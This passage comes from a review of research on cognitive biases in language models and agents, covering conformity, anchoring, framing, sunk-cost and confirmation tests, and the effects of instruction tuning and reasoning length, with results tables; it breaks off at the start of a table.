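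Bose ran the conformity task on two of Meta's Llama models and on gpt-oss-120B, and the other four tasks on gpt-oss-120B alone. The table shows gpt-oss-120B's results on four of the five tasks when it was given no persona. Zero means no effect, and the last column shows the benchmarks Bose took from earlier research on people.

| Effect | Hidden, textbook | Hidden, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People |
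|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

### Conformity and framing

In Solomon Asch's experiment, participants had to pick the line that matched a reference line after several accomplices of the experimenter had all given the same wrong answer. In Bose's version, the model read the wrong answers in a transcript before giving its own. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt hid the purpose, but it followed the group in 83.3 percent of trials with the textbook lines when the prompt named the experiment. It identified the correct line in its answers before switching to the group's choice, so it had not misjudged the lines. Without a persona, the Llama models followed the group in less than 1 percent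 of trials, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

Adding the cooperative persona to the named condition changed this. Llama 3.3 70B then followed the group in 46.2 percent of trials with lines but only 3.8 percent with symbols, as it would if it were recalling the specific experiment. With symbols instead of lines, the rate for gpt-oss-120B fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 percent, which Bose takes as a sign of a more general mechanism. Without the persona, however, that model's rate fell from 83.3 to 39.2 percent. The persona sentence says the character values group harmony highly, so it may have produced much of the conformity by itself.

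The framing effect also appeared only when the prompt named it. In the hidden condition, gpt-oss-120B took the sure option almost every time under both wordings. In the named condition with the textbook problem, it took the sure option in 99.4 percent of answers to the gains version and 37.5 percent to the losses version.

A strong preference for the sure option could hide a weak framing effect, because the answers have little room to vary. The sceptical persona partly tests for this. In the hidden condition, it lowered the share of sure choices to about half under both wordings, and there was still no clear effect in the human direction. The difference was 0.04 with the textbook problem and −0.14 with the invented one. When the prompt named the experiment, the same persona reversed the effect, to −0.32 and −0.46.

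The effect was smaller on the textbook problem than on the invented one, which is evidence against the model having repeated the published percentages. The model may instead have learned the general pattern that framing experiments are supposed to show, and produced it when the prompt asked for a framing experiment. Researchers using standard test batteries have found framing effects in many models without naming the bias, though on other problems, so the result for gpt-oss-120B when the experiment was hidden may not hold for models in general.

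### Anchoring on known and invented quantities

Bose's anchoring index is 0 when the anchor has no effect and 1 when estimates move as far as the anchor does. The wheel of fortune experiment scores about 0.36. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B scored exactly 0 with every persona, named or hidden. On questions about invented quantities, such as figures for a fictional commodity, it scored between 0.90 and 1.01.

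This looks like extreme bias, but it may be a sensible use of information. A careful estimator who receives a number from someone else might combine it with their own guess:

estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × own guess

The weight w should be near 0 for someone who knows the answer and near 1 for someone who knows nothing and has reason to think the number is informative. The results for gpt-oss-120B match both extremes. Bose accepts this reading as equally plausible, and concludes that the model, unlike people, doesn't rely partly on anchors when it has partial knowledge. But the experiment had no questions designed to test partial knowledge, so it can't show how the model would answer them.

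Other work suggests that confidence matters more than accuracy in resisting anchors. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models could resist anchors when confident but wrong, while those with low confidence were susceptible even when accurate. A weight that depends on confidence would produce this pattern.

The defence fails if the anchor is openly random, as it was in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. A consistent estimator would then give the same guess whichever number came up, even for a quantity it knew nothing about.

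### A test that may have been too easy

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. In nine of the twelve combinations, mentioning an earlier investment made no difference to how often gpt-oss-120B chose to continue. In the other three, the difference was below 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 points for people.

The problems stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, which almost tells the model the answer. A model could follow that advice every time and still show a sunk-cost effect when the prospects are uncertain. A study by Pagliaro gives the result some support. Bose describes it as finding weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

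### Refusals as missing data

In the fifth task, the model belonged to a group formed on a trivial basis and divided points between members of its own group and members of another group. People tend to favour their own group even when a coin toss decides who belongs to it. The textbook version used supporters of the painters Klee and Kandinsky, and the invented version used groups with nonsense names whose members were chosen by a coin toss.

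The model gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide the points. Without a persona, naming the experiment raised the refusal rate from 14.4 to 23.8 percent for the painters' groups but lowered it from 19.4 to 10.0 percent for the coin-flip groups. With either persona, the rate never exceeded 4.4 percent. Bose almost missed this result because the program that sorted the answers searched for straight apostrophes, while the refusals used curly ones, so it at first counted them as unreadable output.

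Refusals make the remaining answers hard to interpret. Suppose favouritism is scored from −1 (the other group gets everything) to 1 (the model's own group gets everything), 24 percent of answers are refusals, and the rest average 0.25. The average over all trials would be 0.19 if the model would have split the points evenly in the refused trials, 0.43 if it would have given its own group everything, and −0.05 if it would have given the other group everything. We can't tell from the data which is closest. Comparing conditions is harder still, because each has a different share of missing answers. Bose therefore treats the refusals as the main finding and reports the favouritism scores, which reached about 0.25, only with a warning.

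Two further tasks failed for other reasons. In one, the model decided whether to grant a burdensome request from someone who had or had not done it a favour. The cooperative persona always agreed and the sceptical one almost never did, which left no room for the favour to change the decision. The other task tested for the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose compared the model's estimates with the actual preferences of a "population" made up of repeated samples from the same model. The samples agreed with each other far more than people do, so the model appeared to underestimate consensus. An outside population would have avoided this problem.

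### Does naming the experiment act as an instruction?

The phrase "Asch conformity experiment" contains the word "conformity", and instruction tuning trains models to do what the user seems to want, so the 83.3 percent may show that the model was following a hint. This explanation works less well for framing, because the name of that effect does not reveal which wording should lead to which choice. The model probably had to use what it had learned about such experiments to produce the human pattern. Naming the sunk-cost effect also failed to produce it, so the model did not act out every bias that the prompt named.

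Bose proposes telling the model the wrong name for the experiment, for example by calling the conformity task a study of anchoring. If the model still conformed, the word "conformity" could not be the reason. Bose has not yet run this test.

People seem less sensitive to this kind of information. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites Mummolo and Peterson (2019), who found that telling participants the hypothesis did not change the effects in an experiment with more than 12,000 people. A model that conforms five times in six when given the name of the experiment, and never without it, is a poor substitute for such participants.

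Hiding the purpose can also confound the experiment. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that researchers can't blind models to the experimental condition as they can blind people, because a model reads the wording of the condition as a request to describe a plausible scenario and fills in the background to match. If a prompt raises the price of a jar of jam, the model may also assume a more expensive shop or a better jam, so the experiment no longer varies only the price. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) recommends telling the model which feature the researchers are randomising and what distribution they draw its values from.

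Researchers can follow that advice and still hide the experiment's purpose by explaining how a number was chosen without naming the bias or the expected result. In an anchoring test, they could tell the model that a computer drew the number at random. This is harder in a framing test, because describing the alternative wording would show the model that the two versions are equivalent.

### Variation between wordings

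According to Bose, Pagliaro's *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026) measured eleven biases in eight models with a Bias Strength Index, based on pairs of control and treatment prompts. The analysis separated random variation between answers from variation between different wordings of the same test. For most biases, the wording contributed more to the uncertainty, and more runs cannot remove that source of error.

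If a researcher uses W wordings and runs each one R times, the standard error of the average bias score is roughly

√(σ_w²/W + σ_r²/(W × R))

where σ_w is the spread between wordings and σ_r is the spread between runs of the same wording. Suppose σ_w is 0.15 and σ_r is 0.3. A thousand runs of one wording give a standard error of 0.15, almost all of it from the choice of wording. A hundred runs of each of ten wordings cost the same and give a standard error of about 0.05.

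This helps explain why Pagliaro's two significance tests gave different results. Many of the effects were significant in an analysis of the individual answers, but not in a conservative test that compared wordings. An effect can be reliable for the sentences a researcher wrote even when it is uncertain whether the bias holds in general.

The same concern applies to PsyAgentBench, which used one textbook scenario and one invented scenario for each task. Its confidence intervals cover only variation between runs, so the rise in the framing effect from 0.62 to 0.79 could come from the particular invented story. Bose's difference between 0 and 83.3 percent conformity is much harder to attribute to wording, although Bose could have learned more by testing several versions of the named prompt.

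Liu and colleagues found less sensitivity to wording. They rewrote the role description, the personal details and the instructions without changing the information, and their agreement score changed by at most 8.8 percentage points. Varying how much the prompt told the model about its persona changed the score by more than 32 points. This check covered only two models and two studies. The score measures agreement about whether an effect exists, so a bias could double in size between wordings without changing that conclusion. Knipper and colleagues measured resistance to bias directly and found that adding detail to the prompt increased resistance to some biases and reduced it for others.

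### Controls for a sound test

A researcher who wants to show that a model has a bias of its own needs at least four controls.

- Use several wordings of each problem, and count the wordings as the independent observations. Some should leave room for answers to move in either direction, which the sunk-cost problems did not.
- Include invented content alongside the textbook version, and check that the model can do the invented task when nothing is pushing it toward a wrong answer. Answering alone, the Llama models made errors in up to 10 percent of trials with Bose's symbol strings, while gpt-oss-120B made almost none. For anchoring, some questions should give the model partial information.
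- Hide the purpose of the test in the main condition. Prompts that give the right name and the wrong name can then show how much the model responds to the label.
- Count refusals separately from unreadable answers and report both for every condition. Where refusals are common, give the range of results that the missing answers would allow.

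## Experiments that vary training and reasoning time

Tests of finished models can show that one company's model anchors more than another's, but not why. The models differ in pretraining text, tuning data and size, and any of these could be responsible. To find a cause, researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. They can vary the pretraining, the tuning data, the amount of reasoning before an answer or, most directly, the model's internal activations while it runs. Cheung, Maier and Lieder varied the tuning by comparing the pretrained and chatbot versions of Llama 3.1, and found the two moral biases they studied only in the chatbot version.

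### Before and after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their tuned versions on three biases. One is the decoy effect, in which preference between two products changes when a third is added that is clearly worse than one of them. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. A third phone that costs $450 and has a rating of 50 is worse than the second in both respects, so it should not affect the choice between the first two, but it tends to make the second more appealing to people.

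The certainty effect is an extra preference for guaranteed outcomes. Many people prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. If u is the value a person places on a prize, and winning nothing has a value of zero, the first choice implies

0.20 × u($4,000) > 0.25 × u($3,000)

Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80 × u($4,000) > u($3,000), so the same person should also take the gamble in the second pair.

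Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, if all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, it does not follow that some diamonds are transparent, because the transparent gems could all be other stones. The control version replaces "diamonds" and "gems" with nonsense words but keeps the same structure.

The bias score was the share of treatment answers that chose a target option minus the share of control answers that did. For belief bias, the target was the correct answer, and belief and logic agreed in the treatment arguments.

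| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 (DaVinci-003), tuned | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct, tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score in the table was higher after tuning, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results were less clear. Pretrained GPT-3 almost always chose whichever option came last. Flan-T5 almost always preferred the more expensive product even without a decoy, so a decoy meant to promote that product could hardly make it more popular.

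The pretrained models may have scored near zero on belief bias because they were guessing. In the GPT-3 family, belief bias rose with accuracy on the arguments. Tuning may therefore have created the biases, or it may have made the models capable enough to show biases they already had. One result favours the second explanation. When the researchers added a few unrelated example questions to show pretrained Mistral the format, its certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of the tuned version. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low. The developers had tuned their models on different data, so the study could not separate the effect of the tuning data from that of the pretrained model.

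### Swapping the tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning using OLMo-7B and T5-11B, models whose training data and methods are public. The developers' tuned versions of the two models differed in their biases. The certainty effect was −0.13 in OLMo and 0.17 in T5, and belief bias on valid arguments was −0.32 in OLMo and 0.50 in T5.

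The researchers first measured how much of a bias score is due to chance. Training is partly random because a number called the random seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. The researchers tuned each model three times on its original data, changing only the seed. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another.

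Averaging over the three seeds recovered part of the original pattern. The averaged scores correlated with those of the developers' own tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The match may have been imperfect partly because the researchers saved money by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They also cut T5's tuning data from 15 million examples to 350,000.

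The researchers then tuned each pretrained model on both Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers had used, is a collection of conversations with an assistant. Flan, which T5's developers had used, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers used three seeds for each combination, which produced 12 models. They scored each model on 32 biases, 30 of them from the battery by Malberg and colleagues, and treated the 32 scores as a point in space, so that models with similar biases are close together. The models should group by tuning data if that data determines their biases, and by pretrained model if pretraining does.

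| How the models are grouped | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models built from the same pretrained model were about 11 percent closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4 percent for models tuned on the same data. Grouping by tuning data was not significantly better than chance in this comparison, but it was when the researchers used scores for individual scenarios. Even then, pretraining mattered more. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully tuned on the same two collections of conversations.

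An 11 percent difference leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, so the result does not show that biased writing in the text caused the biases. Testing this would require pretraining the same model on different texts, which the researchers considered too expensive.

### How tuning can strengthen a bias that pretraining set

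Itzhak and colleagues reconcile the two studies by distinguishing a latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from the bias observed in its answers. A pretrained model might have a slight preference for guaranteed prizes that rarely shows, because the model often continues the text with another question or picks an option by its position. Once tuning has trained the model to answer the question, the preference affects its answers.

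On this account, tuning data can increase a model's certainty effect without containing any examples about guaranteed prizes, and the same data can affect another model differently. The swap gave some support for this. On the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments, most models built on OLMo kept negative scores and most built on T5 kept positive scores, whichever data the researchers used.

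The evidence comes from fairly light tuning of small models. Developers now do much more training after pretraining, including long periods of reinforcement learning, which may change biases more than the light tuning did.

### Giving models more time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many psychologists attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgement and argue that slower deliberation can correct them. If a model's reasoning works like human deliberation, more of it should reduce bias. Kraishan tested this prediction in October 2026 with 30 vignettes from the battery by Malberg and colleagues. There were five vignettes for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains), escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing course of action), availability and confirmation.

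The seven models came from four families, and Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same family. For OpenAI, the non-reasoning model was GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off. Kraishan asked the reasoning models to use at most 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens, and recorded how many they used.

| Reasoning model | Comparison | Average tokens used at the three limits |
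|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking version | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437, 575, 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | The same model without reasoning | 116, 118, 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,555, 1,605, 1,617 |
| Qwen3, thinking version | Qwen3, instruct version | 1,321, 1,440, 1,436 |

The limits worked as intended only for Claude. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting because the service that passed on the requests converted all three limits into the same effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore related bias to the number of tokens each model used rather than to its limit.

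Reasoning models were not reliably less biased than their sibling models. Their average bias, ignoring direction, was slightly larger in all four families, with an overall difference of 0.031 (95 percent interval from −0.010 to 0.074, p = .157). The interval includes zero, so the study does not show that reasoning makes bias worse. It does suggest that any average benefit on these problems was small compared with the sibling models' average score of around 0.25.

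More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias either. In Claude, which had the widest controlled range of reasoning lengths, the bias hardly changed between no reasoning and several hundred tokens. In GPT-5.1 it rose slightly, but there were effectively only two levels of reasoning, so this result mostly repeats the comparison between reasoning and no reasoning.

### Biases that run in reverse

Averaged over all models and settings, only anchoring ran in the human direction.

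| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | p, corrected for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 |

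In the framing problems, as Malberg and colleagues describe them, the model doesn't face the disease problem but rates something on a seven-point scale after reading a percentage in positive or negative terms. For example, it might read that a supplier delivers 80 percent of orders on time, or that the supplier delivers 20 percent late. People usually give a lower rating after the negative wording, but Kraishan's models gave a higher one, by about two points on average.

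This reversed effect is still sensitivity to wording, because the two descriptions contain the same information and should receive the same rating. A model that rates the supplier 4 for "80 percent on time" and 6 for "20 percent late" might prefer a worse supplier, described as 25 percent late, to the one described as 80 percent on time. Auditors who looked only for the human bias would miss this error.

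Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational-sounding answers may have made them overcorrect, but the experiment did not test this. The reversal is surprising because Malberg and colleagues found an average framing score of 0.41 in the human direction with problems from the same battery. Kraishan used newer models, fewer problems and repeated answers, and could not tell which of these differences mattered. A mistake in handling answer scales that run backwards could also reverse the sign. Kraishan released the data and code, so other researchers can check for this mistake.

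Loss aversion had the largest average reversal, but results varied widely across its five problems. Kraishan notes that someone who always chose the option with the highest expected value would produce the same reversal. If so, the control and treatment versions differ in something that matters to the choice, and the shift may not be an error. The loss aversion problems account for roughly a third or more of the average bias size, which weakens the comparison between reasoning models and their sibling models. If reasoning leads a model to maximise expected value, its loss aversion score could move further from zero even as its choices become more consistent.

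### Restating the anchor

Kraishan also tried instructing the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering the anchoring problems. This lowered average anchoring on all five problems and in five of the seven models, although anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3. The average reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and was not quite statistically significant (p = .057).

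Five problems are too few for a test based only on the direction of change to reach the usual 5 percent significance threshold. If the instruction had no effect, the chance of all five moving in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 percent. Testing more problems could show whether the reduction is real, but a reduction of this size would still leave most of the anchoring in place.

The small number of problems limits the other results too, because the biases may look different in other scenarios. The study also can't show what happens beyond about 3,400 tokens of reasoning. The newest models it tested date from late 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

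### Studies that found less bias in reasoning models

Other researchers have found that reasoning helps. In the battery by Knipper and colleagues, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.82 for resistance to framing, compared with 0.60 for Qwen2.5-32B, the model it was built from. QwQ-32B was ahead on all eight biases, by 0.19 on representativeness and only 0.05 on anchoring, although the researchers describe the benefit as limited to framing. But DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 70B had almost the same average resistance as Llama 3.3 70B (0.738 against 0.740).

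The disagreement with Kraishan may come partly from the measures used. The resistance score counts only answers that match the human bias, so a model with a reversed bias can look resistant. In the problem about two surgeons, a model that always preferred the surgeon described by a death rate would choose correctly for the wrong reason.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested anchoring in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* by having models negotiate the prices of 161 products from online advertisements. In one condition, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. They measured how much this reduced the buyer's utility, which is 0 at the buyer's highest acceptable price and 1 at the buyer's target. Utility fell by 0.41 with Qwen2.5 and by 0.26 with QwQ. For an apartment where the buyer wanted to pay $1,530 and the seller wanted $2,550, those drops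 would cost the buyer about $290 and $185.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 lost 0.40, no better than GPT-4o's 0.38. When the researchers told the buyers about the seller's tactic, o1's loss fell to 0.20 and GPT-4o's only to 0.32. With the same warning, QwQ lost nothing on average. A high opening price is a real negotiating tactic, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, so a smaller loss may reflect better bargaining as well as less anchoring.

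In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions, such as how many fjords Norway has. The two reasoning models had the lowest shares of clearly anchored answers, 22 percent for Qwen3 and 25 percent for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, had 27 percent. The researchers did not compare the reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same models, so differences in size or general ability could explain the small gap.

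*Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on emergency medical cases, 24 of which had misleading initial findings. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed on 6.9 percent of its attempts at those 24 cases, and the related DeepSeek-V3.1 failed on 22.2 percent. But two other reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, had the highest failure rates, and the researchers rejected the simple explanation that reasoning reduces anchoring. The study also had no versions of these cases without the misleading findings, and R1 scored higher than V3.1 across all the cases, so R1 may have failed less often because it was better at diagnosis.

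Two further results are closer to Kraishan's. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that Lou and Sun found anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested whether models could discover a hidden rule. Switching on a thinking mode made them succeed more often but did not reduce their confirmation bias.

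The kind of question may explain some of the disagreement over anchoring. A model can estimate the number of fjords from what it knows about Norway, and a buyer in a negotiation has a target price to argue from. Reasoning can bring in this information and weaken the anchor's effect. Kraishan's anchoring problems mostly give the model little information besides the anchor, since general knowledge doesn't determine what share of a budget a manager should allocate. Bose found a similar contrast without varying reasoning. Anchors had no effect on answers about familiar facts but almost completely determined answers about invented quantities. Researchers could test this explanation by switching reasoning on and off in one model, with questions that range from familiar facts to matters of pure judgement.

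## Biases in conversations and in agents that search for evidence

In a single-question test, the researcher chooses everything the model reads. An agent, a language model that takes actions such as searching or calling software tools, chooses much of what it reads. If it starts with a wrong idea, it may search for the wrong thing, fail to open opposing evidence, or read that evidence and still answer wrongly. All three failures can produce the same wrong answer, so researchers need to record each step to tell them apart. Conversations raise a similar problem, because a user's earlier messages become part of the prompt for later answers.

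### Invented worlds with known answers

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models as search agents, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A program generated 1,000 small worlds, each with a question, a correct answer and 19 to 29 short documents about fictional people and events, so the models could not rely on recall. Each agent had a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with short snippets, and a tool for opening one document in full. The program labelled every document by the answer it supported, so the researchers could see where a search went wrong.

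In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three of the 20 documents support the correct answer, Ines Ashdown, two support Maren Morrow, and the other 15 are irrelevant. The first page of results contained one document for each name and one irrelevant document. The two conditions differed only in whether the Morrow or the Ashdown document came first. The agent had three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched, opened the Morrow and Ashdown documents, reported that they conflicted and declined to choose.

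### The order of search results

Putting the misleading document first made nine of the ten models give the wrong name more often. For comparison, Xiao and Yu also put the full text of all five relevant documents in the prompt, again with either a misleading or a correct one first.

| Model | Rise in wrong answers when searching (points) | Rise with all evidence supplied (points) | Searches ending without a choice |
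|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (uncertain) | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

When models were given all the evidence, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable order effect. But besides removing the need to search, this task can also give the model more evidence. An agent that uses its three calls to search once and read the two conflicting documents has one source for each name and little reason to prefer either, while a model given all five documents can see that three support one name and two support the other. Part of the order effect may therefore come from how agents break ties.

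The measure also does not count changes between correct answers and refusals to choose. With all the evidence supplied, GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly in 125 of 200 trials when a misleading document came first and in 141 when a correct one did. Almost all the other trials ended without a choice, so the rise in wrong answers was close to zero. GLM-5's small effect during search also needs careful interpretation, because the model chose a name in only about 9 percent of the trials with the misleading document first, and nearly all of those choices were wrong.

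The records show two kinds of failure. When the misleading document was listed first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong name in the 58 trials where it opened the correct document, but it did so in 43 percent of the 142 trials where it didn't open it. MiniMax gave the wrong name in 66 percent of trials even after opening the correct document.

### Order effects with less artificial documents

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a publicly available research agent on 36 tasks from an existing collection of documents for and against various claims. In each of 108 pairs of runs, they ranked the supporting documents first in one run and the opposing documents first in the other. Both runs began with the same query, but by the fourth search the agent was issuing different queries in 63.9 percent of the pairs. They scored each document from −1 to 1 according to which side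 it supported. After the agent had read two documents, the average score of those documents differed by 0.58 between the two rankings.

This figure describes what the agent read, not what its reports concluded. It still shows why checking a report's citations isn't enough, since every citation can be accurate even if the agent read mostly one side.

The researchers also built a method that uses a single run to estimate what the full set of documents supports. It predicts every document's score, then corrects the predictions using the documents that the agent read, giving more weight to those the agent was unlikely to select. This cut the gap between rankings to 0.07. However, predictions made without using what the agent read had no gap and were almost as accurate, with an average error of 0.240 compared with 0.229 for the full method. The method also needs a complete list of the documents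 and the probability that the agent selects each one, which a search of the open web does not provide.

### Continuing down a dead end

To study sunk costs, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of unsuccessful earlier work. In one task, the agent had to find which organisation the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials founded. The useful documents lead from the curator's delegation to Dagny Hollman, and from Hollman to Cobalt Laboratories. Another set leads from the organising committee to a different person and organisation, and never reaches the answer. The agent started with ten searches along this second route in its history and could make 12 more tool calls.

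A long history might distract an agent whatever it contains. The researchers therefore made a neutral history with the same number of steps and nearly the same length, using irrelevant documents. They counted a change of strategy when most of the documents returned by at least one search came from the useful route. If p₀, p_N and p_D are the rates of change with no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history, then

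p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The first bracket measures the effect of having any long history, and the second measures the effect of the dead end. For Qwen3-Next, the three rates were 100, 87 and 23.5 percent, so the long history lowered the rate by 13 points and the dead end lowered it by another 63.5. The dead end lowered the rate by 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven other models and had no effect on MiniMax. Fable 5 was left out because its safety filter blocked the invented histories.

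Whether the prompt described the earlier work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference. Responsibility for the original decision is one of the classic explanations for why people persist with a failing project. The agents may instead have been continuing the pattern of recent searches, which would also waste effort but would need a different remedy.

In an investment task, too, being responsible for a failing choice did not lead a model to invest more in it. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, had OpenAI's o4-mini choose one of two company divisions for a $10 million investment, then divide another $20 million between them. When the chosen division had done badly, the model gave it $4.65 million on average. It gave slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had made the first choice. People in the original experiment invested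 most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

In a later version of the task, Barkett and colleagues told the model to play an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades and held stock options tied to it. The model gave that division 69 percent of the money. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the options gave the character a financial reason to support the division and the prompt encouraged the model to act as such an executive would.

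### Starting with a wrong hypothesis

Xiao and Yu's third experiment tested confirmation bias. In one world, the agent had eight tool calls to find out who wrote the fictional Tannerholt Meridian Tables. The user either asked only the question or also said they believed it was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The correct answer was Dagny Vantiel. Three documents supported each name, but a careful reader could choose between them because those for Vantiel were first-hand records from the time, while those for Corvane were written later.

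The next table shows how much the wrong suggestion lowered accuracy and the share of trials in which counter-evidence appeared in the search results or the agent opened it. The last column covers only trials in which the agent received the suggestion and opened counter-evidence.

| Model | Loss of accuracy (points) | Fall in finding counter-evidence | Fall in opening it | Wrong name despite opening it |
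|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no detectable accuracy. The two OpenAI models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but often did not open it. The remaining three models opened it nearly as often as before but still made more mistakes.

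The search tool contributed to the OpenAI models' losses. After the wrong suggestion, 79 percent of Luna's queries contained the suggested name, up from 14 percent. A keyword search for "Maren Corvane" returns documents that mention that name. A search engine that also matched the meaning of the question might return more evidence for the other name.

Following the user's suggestion can also be useful. When the user suggested the correct name, Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 points. Since a wrong suggestion lowered it by 43.5 points, suggestions would improve Luna's accuracy overall if users were right more than about 59 percent of the time. The experiment therefore can't separate confirmation bias from trust in the user or a tendency to agree. When the models stated their own hypothesis before searching, the effects on accuracy were smaller and less consistent.

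Agents can also seek confirmation when no user suggests an answer. *Failing to Falsify* used a task in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them by testing other triples. In the original study, the rule was any three rising numbers. Someone who guessed "even numbers rising by two" would learn little from testing 8, 10, 12, but testing 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess was too narrow. In similar games with other rules, for every 100 tests that fitted their current guess, the 11 model set-ups proposed between 14 and 72 that contradicted it. Set-ups with a higher proportion of contradicting tests tended to be more successful. However, a test that fits the guess is not always a sign of bias, because it can disprove a guess that is broader than the real rule.

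An agent may open counter-evidence, or even raise it itself, and still not use it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a DeepSeek agent that rejected a hypothesis after testing it on artificial data. The agent considered whether the data might be unrealistically difficult but dismissed the possibility for irrelevant reasons, even though an earlier version of the data, with stronger signals, had produced 100 percent accuracy.

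### Why more counter-evidence did not always help

Xiao and Yu tried adding one of two instructions to the prompt in the trials with a wrong suggestion. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Search against: opening | Search against: accuracy | Read both sides: opening | Read both sides: accuracy |
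|---|---|---|---|---|
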